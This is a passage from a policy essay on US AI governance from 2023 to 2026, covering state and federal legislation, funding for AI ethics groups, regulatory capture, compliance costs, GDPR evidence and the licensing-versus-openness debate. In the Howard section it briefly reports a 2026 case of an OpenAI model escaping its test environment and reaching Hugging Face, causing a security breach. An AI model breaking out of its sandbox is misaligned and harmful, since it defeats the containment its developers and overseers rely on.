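President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It also called for guidance to stop landlords and benefits agencies from discriminating through software, for ways to label synthetic media that could deceive people, and for work on AI's effects on jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of hypothetical harms would distract legislators, welcomed the order's breadth.

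This is the best example of alarm leading to wider action. Alarm may not explain all of it, because the White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and officials might have turned parts of it into an order anyway.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulating AI* that his administration presented Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation. The revocation ended the provisions on landlords and benefits along with the reporting duties for large models. This is a drawback of broad documents, since a measure included because of an alarm can also be lost when the response to that alarm is repealed.

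Present harms got more attention in Congress than at the Bletchley summit. From September to December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums to teach senators about AI. One covered alignment and "doomsday scenarios", and others covered work, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright. The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to figures cited by Hatz and colleagues.

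Very little of this became law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counts only one federal statute between 2023 and 2025 with implications for private developers and users of AI. That statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Congress neglected extinction risk along with most other AI harms in those years.

### Advisers in Congress

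In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service placed the fellows. Open Philanthropy was also the largest funder of work on existential risk from AI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would bind technology companies now.

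Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that the fellows held a range of views and that Horizon did not direct their work. Defenders also pointed out that outside organizations have placed scientists in congressional offices for decades, because the offices can't afford enough technical staff.

The reporting established that people with links to one funder had access, but not what they changed. An externally funded fellow also adds to an office's capacity. Suppose an office has one aide, who spends 40 hours a week on present harms, and then receives a fellow who spends 30 hours on extreme risks and 10 on deepfakes. Extreme risks now take up more than a third of the office's AI work, yet present harms get 50 hours instead of 40. Present harms would get less attention only if the fellow also changed what the first aide or the senator worked on. This may well happen, because a senator's own time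 doesn't grow with the staff. Comparing offices that received fellows with similar offices that applied for one and didn't get one would help show whether it does.

Industry has been more heavily represented at the state level. Migineishvili and colleagues report that New Jersey's AI task force heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from companies, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

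### What officials wrote about

Two research groups have used the same list of 24 risks to count the risks in official American documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Migineishvili and colleagues read the reports of 18 state committees on AI.

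| Risk | Federal documents | State committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 44% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 11% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 61% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 0% |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 16% |
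| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 44% |

AI pursuing its own goals, the danger that worries AI safety researchers most, appears in fewer than half as many federal documents as discrimination does. None of the state committees raised it, although it appears in 48% of the research papers and reports that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison.

The federal figures are less comforting for people worried about jobs or the environment. Only seven of the 36 documents that mention inequality and worse jobs describe measures against them in any detail, and only two of the 38 that mention environmental harm do. But the figure for loss of control was not much higher, at ten of 38. If weapons and dangerous capabilities are counted as part of the alarm about AGI, the federal documents also contain more of it than this comparison suggests. These two categories can't simply be added together,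 because one document may mention both.

Hung and colleagues pool six years of data and mix proposals with enacted law, so their counts can't show whether discrimination received a smaller share of attention after the spring of 2023. They used a language model to sort the proposals and laws. Their archive also leaves out general laws, such as civil rights statutes, that apply to software without mentioning it, so a harm with a low count may still be regulated.

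The state committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its dangers, and 11 of the 18 named economic growth as one of their purposes. Their reports barely considered slowing or refusing adoption. If these committees paid too little attention to an AI harm, excitement about AI is a more likely cause than fear of extinction.

Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in two waves, one in the spring of 2022 and the other between 9 May and 20 June 2023, so the extinction statement came out partway through the second. Majorities across the two waves expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation in the coming decades. Support for regulating AI rose between the waves, and by the second most Republicans favoured it. ChatGPT also appeared between the waves, so we can't tell how much the warnings contributed to the rise. Still, officials clearly remained concerned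 about familiar harms after the warnings began.

### What the states enacted

State legislatures have passed most of America's AI laws. Several organisations count them, and their totals differ because some include laws on driverless cars, study groups and tax breaks. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of 159 for 2025, while *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, gives 136 by late November. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) gives figures up to 1 July 2026.

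| Subject | 2025 | To 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | 159 | 109 |
| Deepfakes | 65 | no count |
| Chatbots | 5 | 14 |
| Frontier models | 2 | 0, with one bill awaiting signature |
| Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination | 0 | Colorado scaled back its 2024 law |
| Data centres (counted separately) | 37 | 28 |

The rows don't all use the same definition, because the deepfake figure comes from MultiState and the 2025 figures for chatbots and frontier models come from Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026).

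Deepfake laws made up 48% of MultiState's total, and the two frontier laws, in California and New York, made up about 1%. Counting laws this way overstates the difference in effort, because a one-page bill that makes sexual deepfakes a crime counts as much as a frontier law that took two years of bargaining. MultiState found that only 26 of the 136 laws put duties on private developers or on the businesses that use their systems, and many of these covered a single trade, such as therapy or nursing.

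Chatbots became the main subject of state AI legislation in 2026. Babwah Brennen counts more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from a group that lobbies for start-ups, counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states. Most of the 14 new chatbot laws build on earlier laws in California and New York that deal with self-harm and with sexual content involving minors. Of the states that passed companion-chatbot or similar laws, eight had Republican governments and six had Democratic ones. States also passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI.

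Employment got less attention from legislators. The Future of Privacy Forum lists two laws under employment, one from Illinois in 2024 and one from New York City in 2023, and none from 2025. Job loss is the most common fear about AI in Anthropic's survey, so legislators weren't just following the public's worries.

Discrimination is the present harm that most plausibly lost out. Colorado passed the first broad law against discriminatory software in 2024, and lawmakers elsewhere introduced dozens of similar bills in 2025, all of which failed. Colorado delayed its own law, and its governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). Babwah Brennen calls the outcome a near total collapse of such protection.

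Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, found that 11.7% of the industry-focused AI bills introduced in 2025 concerned high-risk or automated decisions and another 9.6% employment, compared with 2.9% for frontier models. Few of the bills on automated decisions and employment would have been introduced if alarm about AGI had starved them of attention. They were opposed rather than neglected. Virginia's bill passed both chambers before the governor vetoed it, and Colorado's legislators argued about theirs for two years. Babwah Brennen and colleagues attribute the retreat partly to the Trump administration's campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which fits the timing much better than the alarm of 2023 does.

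The administration may also have influenced which subjects states turned to instead. In an executive order of December 2025, it threatened states that passed "onerous" AI laws, but listed child safety and data centre infrastructure among the subjects it would leave alone. States were active on both in 2026, although public anger would probably have led them to act anyway.

California offers a rough check on whether laws on frontier models use up the capacity a legislature needs for other AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum lists eight California AI laws from 2024 and 2025, and only one is about frontier models. The others cover matters such as companion chatbots, training data and AI presented as a doctor. But California has a full-time legislature with a large staff, so we can't infer from its record how a legislature that meets for 60 days a year would manage. Such a legislature could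 find the trade-off much harder.

### Votes and bans in the autumn of 2026

Local institutions acted on present issues while alarm about extinction was at its height. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

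On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, most of which would restrict building. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

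These results show that talk of extinction left some room for other issues, but they are weaker evidence about how agendas form. Ballot measures usually have to qualify weeks or months before an election, so most of these must have been under way before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. School boards and town voters, unlike national leaders, also never had to choose between the two subjects, because they have no power over frontier models. That September, national leaders spent their time on AI with the heads of the leading companies, at the UN Security Council and the White House.

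Public alarm about AI risk may even have helped the opponents of data centres, because people who had just heard that AI might kill everyone had one more reason to vote against them. A poll that asked voters for their reasons could test this.

### Where the money went

Some of the best-known critics of talk about human extinction from AI received more grant money. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are two of the main funders of AI ethics groups.

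| Recipient and donor | 2021 grant | Per year | 2023 grant | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League (Ford) | $570,000 over 5 years | $114,000 | $1.33 million over 3 years | $443,000 |
| Distributed AI Research Institute (Ford) | $1 million over 3 years | $333,000 | $1.1 million over 2 years | $550,000 |
| AI for the People (MacArthur) | $200,000 over 2 years | $100,000 | $350,000 over 2 years | $175,000 |

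Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the alarm of that spring. MacArthur's may have come earlier in the year. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so even the August decisions may partly reflect what programme officers thought in 2022. The figures make an immediate collapse in funding implausible, but they could not show a slower decline.

On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, including protecting democracy, rights and workers. Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for the summit, gave a speech that day about people whom AI was already harming. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" Harris was responding directly to the summit's agenda, so at least some of the attention to present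 harms that week was a reaction to the talk of extinction. The pledge may have been too.

The pledge had no timetable, but spread over five years it would come to about $40 million a year. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy was spending about $46 million on AI safety that year. The two sums are close, but McAleese was estimating grants, whereas foundations can partly meet a pledge by relabelling money they would have given anyway. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced a larger programme, Humanity AI, worth $500 million over five years. Safety funding has also grown. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million in a single call for technical safety research.

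Totals like these are weak evidence of displacement unless the money could have gone either way, and most of it probably couldn't. Ford was never likely to fund research on rogue superintelligence. Open Philanthropy divided its budget among AI, pandemics, global health and farm animals, so an extra million for AI safety was more likely to take money from malaria nets than from research on biased software. Public money could more easily have gone either way. Britain gave its frontier AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute, an initial £100 million in 2023. Ministers could have spent that on inspecting the algorithms in the benefits system, though it is unclear whether they would have.

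### What a proper test would compare

Nearly every count of action on present harms has gone up since 2023, but as with news coverage, the rise might have been larger without the alarm. A better test would compare institutions that were more exposed to the alarm with similar ones that were less exposed. As an invented example, suppose two state legislatures each held hearings on 10 bills about present AI harms in the year before an alarm. The technology committee in one state then spends weeks on extinction, and the committee in the other doesn't. The following year the first state holds hearings on 14 such bills and the second on 18. The estimated effect of the alarm is the difference between the two changes:

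(14 − 10) − (18 − 10) = −4

The first state's total rose, but the comparison implies a loss of four hearings. If the second state had reached only 12, the same calculation would give a gain of two, and the alarm would seem to have led to wider action. The method assumes that the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is doubtful if, for example, the first state's committee took up extinction because its members were unusually interested in AI.

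The comparison would be more convincing if it used differences that arose by chance, such as those in legislative calendars. When the extinction statement appeared in May 2023, many states had nearly finished their sessions, while others were still sitting. Researchers would also need to count hearing hours, staff assignments and bills that died without a vote. Enacted laws are the easiest to count, but they come last, after lobbying, vetoes and court rulings have had their effect. The useful data on the alarm of September 2026 don't exist yet, because most state legislatures had already adjourned for the year and will not meet again until January.

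## How restrictive rules can concentrate access to AI

American states have passed very few laws aimed at frontier models, so the claim that fear of AI concentrates control is still mostly a prediction. For it to come true, alarm would have to lead to a demand for action, lawmakers would have to choose a costly rule, and enough companies would have to leave the market or never enter it that only a few providers remain.

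Each step from public concern to concentrated access can fail. Few voters rank AI among their leading issues, so public demand for rules may be weak. Alarmed people also don't all want the same rule, and Americans in Anthropic's survey preferred legal liability to slowing development. A costly rule may not drive any companies out of the market if they are profitable enough to absorb the cost, and those that do leave may have had very few customers.

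"Access" can also mean different things. If one company sold a chatbot to a billion people, they would all have access to AI in the everyday sense, but none of them could inspect the model, modify it or keep using it after the company withdrew it.

### Why a company might want to be regulated

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and businesses buy, often because it keeps competitors out. His argument became known as capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

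Stigler took part of his explanation from Mancur Olson, who studied why some groups organise better than others. As ProMarket (2021) explains, a small, compact group of producers can lobby, finance campaigns and offer politicians later jobs more easily than a mass of poorly informed consumers can. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million AI users $10 a year and gives five companies $200 million each. The companies will all send lawyers to a hearing on the rule, but hardly any users will attend to save $10 a year.

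Stigler's theory is too sweeping. Another ProMarket article lists five core weaknesses in his paper, starting with the overclaim in its most famous line. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Olson's reasoning is also less useful for AI than for a typical industry, because well-organised AI companies have opposing interests in regulation. A developer that sells access to a closed model might gain from a limit on open-weight models, while a company that publishes its models or rents out computers to run them would lose.

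Bruce Yandle, an economist who ran the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. The Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers and Baptists* summarises his argument. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also made the bootleggers richer. Yandle wrote that a carefully constructed regulation can serve anticompetitive goals while citizens believe it serves only the public (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025).

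Reason, a libertarian magazine, has applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" label to AI regulation. In this version, people who fear extinction are the Baptists, and a company that can easily afford a licence is the bootlegger. The two groups can support the same rules without lying or even talking to each other, and an executive can belong to both. Whether AI executives believe their warnings is therefore little help in judging the rules they support.

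The theory also leaves open whether the rule is good, since a Sunday ban might have reduced drinking. A better test is to look at the details on which Baptists and bootleggers should disagree. A company seeking protection wants a licence whose conditions it already meets, while someone who fears extinction wants a regulator that can refuse that company too. If a proposed law could stop the market leader from training its next model, a wish to protect the leader is a poor explanation for the law.

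### Who pays under each kind of rule

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for licensing. Its 24 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They compare voluntary certification, penalties from a regulator after violations, and licences that developers must obtain in advance. They would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, and thought that requiring it for the models of 2023 could be excessive. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed licensing scheme, lists Sam Altman and two US senators among supporters of licensing.

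| Rule | Who pays first | Why it may be harder for small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Anyone who wants to train or release a covered model | They must pay for tests, lawyers and months of waiting before they earn anything |
| Audits and reporting | Developers of covered models | Much of the cost is the same however few customers a model has |
| Liability | Whoever a court blames for a harm | Insurance is expensive, and one judgment can bankrupt them |
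| Limits on open-weight release | Developers who publish their models | They lose free models to build on |

A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, determines which developers these rules cover. Anderljung and colleagues mention 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a possible starting point, which was probably more than anyone had used to train a model by 2023.

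A licence can apply to releasing a model or to training it. Anderljung and colleagues compare a release licence to drug approval and a training licence to the certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights. They see a reason to regulate training as well, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally. Either licence imposes a delay, which hurts newcomers most. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and waits six months for a decision has spent $30 million before making a sale, while an established company can fund itself with revenue from its previous model.

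Audits and reports cause less delay if a company can release a model while an inspector is still working. An open-weight developer can publish test results as easily as any other developer, but a requirement to monitor every copy in use might effectively ban it from publishing the model.

The cost of liability depends more on the damage than on the developer's size, and liability can even favour small companies. A firm with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million, however large the harm, so it may take risks that a richer competitor would avoid. Requiring insurance would correct this, but it would also make liability more like licensing, because insurers would decide who may operate.

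Limits on open-weight release mostly burden people other than the developer. If such limits had stopped Meta from releasing Llama 2's weights, it could still have sold access to the model on its own servers. But university laboratories could not have examined the weights, and hosting companies could not have competed to run the model cheaply.

### How a fixed cost reduces the number of companies

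Suppose every developer, whatever its size, has to spend $2 million a year on audits. That is 10% of revenue for a company with $20 million in sales and 0.1% for one with $2 billion. The numbers in this and later examples are illustrative.

A standard economic model, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, shows how such a cost can change a whole market. Companies sell identical products, and each decides how much to produce. The price is a − bQ, where Q is total output, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b measures how quickly the price falls as output rises. Every company pays c for each unit it makes and a fixed cost F to be in the market at all. When there are n companies, each earns the following profit before paying the fixed cost:

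(a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

New companies enter as long as this is more than F. Setting the two equal gives the number of companies the market can support:

n = (a − c) / √(bF) − 1

With a − c = 10, b = 1 and F = 1, the market can support nine companies. If regulation raises F to 4, it can support four.

With more than half the companies gone, the gap between price and unit cost doubles from 1 to 2, but total output falls by only a ninth, from 9 to 8. Counting companies therefore exaggerates the loss to someone who just wants to use AI, though it may be the right measure if the worry is how few people control it.

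A cost that grows with sales concentrates the market less than a fixed cost does. If a fee adds 1 to the cost of each unit and F stays at 1, the market can still support eight companies. So a regulator who wants to limit concentration has a reason to charge large developers more, or to fund inspections with a levy on sales.

The surviving companies gain nothing in this model, because entry continues until profits only just cover the fixed cost. A company would lobby for the rule only if it had an advantage over its rivals, such as a compliance department it had already paid for. The model also has all companies selling the same product, which is unrealistic for AI, where a better system can win customers from a cheaper one.

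### Computing costs without regulation

Defenders of regulation can reply that frontier AI would be concentrated anyway because computing power is so expensive. Howard (2023), who opposes licensing, provides evidence for this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He puts the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million. He adds that Google has more data than anyone else, designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, and that its products attract users whose behaviour gives it still more data.

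An audit could cost little compared with training a large model. Suppose a chip performs roughly 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 56 million chip-hours and cost about $111 million. A $2 million audit would add less than 2% to that cost.

In the Cournot model, if computing costs already bring F to 3, the formula gives 4.77, so the market has room for four companies. Raising F by 2% lowers the result to 4.72, which still leaves room for four.

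This argument is a good reply to complaints about paperwork, but it is much less convincing about a long delay or a refused licence, which can stop even a well-funded developer. It also doesn't apply to limits on open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model doesn't have to pay for training it, so publication is the main way for people without $100 million to avoid the cost of computing. A ban on publishing weights could therefore concentrate access even if compliance cost developers nothing.

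### Exempting small developers

Lawmakers can try to protect small companies by exempting them. In the Cournot example, suppose the rule that raises F from 1 to 4 applies only to companies that make more than 0.8 units. Each of the nine companies made 1 unit before the rule, so each would be covered unless it cut its output to 0.8 units or less.

The market now settles at ten companies making 0.8 units each. An eleventh would lose money, and if one of the ten grew, it would not earn enough to cover the higher fixed cost. Total output is 8, the same as when the rule applied to everyone and only four companies survived, so the price is also the same. The exemption has preserved the number of companies but not the lower price, because all ten stay small to avoid the rule.

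Companies that stay below a compute threshold can have any number of customers, but they may have to sell less capable models. The number of AI companies could therefore grow while the number offering frontier models shrinks. A fixed threshold also covers more developers as chips become cheaper. If the price of computing halved in the earlier example, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $56 million. Anderljung and colleagues recommend refining the definition over time, partly because better data and algorithms can produce a highly capable model with less computation.

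Most businesses that use AI never train a large model. A five-person company might instead adapt a supplier's model to summarise medical records. The company would be far below any likely regulatory threshold, but the rules still affect it through its supplier. It may pay more if the number of suppliers falls, and a supplier might decide to keep its best model private. For models with some severe risks, Anderljung and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities and restricting fine-tuning (further training on new data). The company's whole product might depend on fine-tuning, and an exemption from filing reports would not protect it from that restriction.

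Anderljung and colleagues tentatively expect the opposite effect. They argue that if large developers have to address dangers before releasing their models, smaller companies can build on those models with more confidence. This is plausible for the medical company, which cannot test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The company would benefit if its supplier blocked only dangerous requests, but it would be worse off if the supplier responded to legal risk by blocking ordinary medical uses too.

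### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits how organisations can collect and use personal data. Regulators began enforcing it in May 2018 and can fine violators up to 4% of global revenue. Economists have studied it closely, and their research provides some of the best evidence on how a demanding technology law affects large and small companies.

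Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 as if from France and recorded which outside companies each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the sites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%, and concentration among suppliers had risen by 17%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook.

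Both overall figures had returned to their earlier levels by the end of the year. In advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% higher at the end of 2018. The overall recovery may have had more to do with enforcement than with competition. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided it was safe to return to their old suppliers. The use of such suppliers had also been growing for years, which makes it hard to know what would have happened without the law.

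Smaller businesses seem to have suffered more. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimates that profits fell by 8% among companies exposed to the law, and by almost twice as much among small technology companies. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2%. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

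Losing a third of all apps doesn't necessarily make a market more concentrated, because the ones that leave may have had few users. Janßen and colleagues expected this of the existing apps that left, since developers already knew how much money those apps made. The loss of new apps is more worrying because nobody can reliably predict which will succeed. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, so the law also discouraged apps that would have succeeded.

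These estimates are less certain than they look. In *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review, Johnson (2023) explains that it is hard to find unaffected companies for comparison, because the law covers foreign businesses that serve EU residents and some companies changed their practices worldwide. He concludes that most of the research finds harm to firms, while the evidence on innovation is more mixed. There were also benefits. Apps became less intrusive, for example, although they had already been moving in that direction.

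The app results probably don't transfer well to rules for frontier models. A single person can make an app, so a few thousand euros for legal advice can determine whether the app is worth launching. The same sum is trivial for a company that spends $100 million on training. The GDPR also covers almost everyone who handles personal data, whereas a compute threshold might cover only a handful of developers. If lawmakers required a licence from every company that modifies a model, the comparison with apps would be much closer.

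The websites' behaviour is more relevant. They were choosing suppliers under legal risk, and a large supplier may have seemed safer. A hospital buying AI under a strict new law might reason the same way and choose a famous company over a newcomer with an equally good product. This could happen even if the law exempted the newcomer, because the hospital might prefer a supplier that an official had inspected.

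Drug approval resembles licensing more closely, because a company must prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Peltzman notes that large, established firms can handle the cost of this far better than small innovators. He adds that the Dodd-Frank reforms, which the United States adopted in 2010 to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the industry. Both examples support the prediction that safety rules favour large companies. They don't show that the rules were a mistake, because people still want their medicines tested.

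### The case for keeping some capabilities from spreading

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for regulating frontier models before release: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, users find ways around safeguards, and models spread quickly. Training a model costs far more than running it, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within a week people had posted the weights on several public websites. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later work found that the imitation fell short.

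The argument for restricting access is strongest for abilities that let one person do enormous damage. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of an assistant that could design a pathogen as dangerous as COVID-19 and order its manufacture by itself. They think that nobody should release such a model and that its developer should consider deleting it.

Suppose one person in ten million would use an AI model to start a pandemic. If 1,000 vetted scientists have access, there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the group includes such a person. If a billion people have access, it probably includes about 100. Even if everyone else wants to help with the defence, a virus can spread around the world before they have made a vaccine.

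*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a broader argument by the journalist Derek Thompson. He thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because new abilities emerge that even the developers didn't know about. In his view, this justifies extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies can release.

Anderljung and colleagues accept that licensing could centralise power, lead to regulatory capture and give governments authority they might abuse. They propose subsidies to help smaller developers comply, action against abuses of market dominance, and a waiting period before regulators can take jobs in the industry. They also want governments to support wide access to useful, low-risk systems. These measures could keep prices down and make regulators more independent, but they would not give outsiders full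 access to a model that the regulator considers too dangerous to share, because the rule is meant to limit that access.

### The case for openness and resilience

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, began his essay as a critical review of the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model locked away and offer the public a restricted service. People inside the company would still have the full model, which they could modify and use to build better ones. If AI became extremely powerful, this group could become more powerful than any government.

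Everyone else would then have a strong reason to get hold of the full model. Howard expects criminals and spies to steal it, and rich companies and states to train their own. Honest people without much money would be left with the restricted service. Howard, Seth Lazar and Arvind Narayanan had already argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

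Howard would regulate uses of AI but not its development. A company that put a model into a medical device would have to show that the device was safe, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He reasons that a model can't cause harm until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. This was always doubtful, because developers have to run a model to test it. In 2026, an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face, causing a security breach before any customer had used the model.

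Howard's claim that a licensing board would have extraordinary power is more convincing than his claim that good people with open models would defeat bad people. The second claim works for software, where thousands of volunteers can find and fix a flaw, but it doesn't address the pathogen example.

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor address that example. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials and equipment as well as instructions, so governments can restrict the materials and equipment whether the instructions came from an AI model or a library. Kapoor and Narayanan later also recommended better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and having trusted experts look for gaps in the defences. Anderljung and colleagues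 also want companies that make DNA to screen orders, but the two sides disagree about whether screening is enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation, their name for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, makes society less resilient. If thousands of products depend on the same model, a flaw in it exposes them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on secrecy is also badly prepared for leaks. And if only a few companies have full access to the best models, only their employees can do some kinds of safety research.

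In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan added that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. They argue that to stop capabilities from spreading, governments would need licensing, limits on open-weight models and perhaps limits on paid access. They expect demands for these restrictions to grow as AI improves. They concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and that early testing could give defenders time to prepare. Even three months could matter a great deal to a hospital with unpatched software.

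Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires money and cooperation from many agencies, and that the US government has done little so far. If a legislature rejects licensing in favour of resilience but doesn't fund it, the public gets neither form of protection.

The advocates of openness also disagree about what should happen if AI becomes far more capable than people. Howard thinks wide access would then matter most, because a small group with sole control could dominate everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this level of capability speculative, but they accept that releasing open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend promoting openness cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with models people have already downloaded.

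Closed models have only a short lead over open-weight models. If open-weight models catch up within months, a rule that doesn't cover them can only briefly prevent a dangerous ability from spreading or keep access concentrated. A rule strict enough to stop the spread would have to cover open-weight models, which would leave only licensed developers and the governments that oversee them with full access to the most capable AI.

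## Who sought which rules from 2023 to 2026, and who gained

No American legislature has passed a law requiring a license to develop the most capable models. Four years of proposals still provide a partial test of the claim that companies want regulation because it keeps competitors out. If the claim is right, the leading developers should have pushed for costly rules, and their smaller rivals should have opposed them.

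### From licences to disclosure

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain capability level, with the power to revoke licences. He also called for safety standards and independent audits. OpenAI then had the most capable model on the market, so critics could easily see the proposal as an attempt to keep competitors out. Altman said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. IBM's witness at the same hearing opposed a new agency.

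Congress did not pass a licensing law, and OpenAI stopped asking for one. While Altman was publicly calling for regulation, his company was lobbying to soften the EU's AI Act, as Perrigo reported in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be disastrous.

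California's SB 1047 was a harder test because it came close to becoming law. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train. According to Lawfare, the bill's main provisions were third-party audits, a means of shutting a model down, and liability for catastrophic harm. They would have applied to a start-up only if it spent that much training one model, or more than $10 million adapting a covered one.

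OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after a backlash from Silicon Valley and other technology companies, according to HSF Kramer's *California Passes Broad Safety and Transparency Law for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

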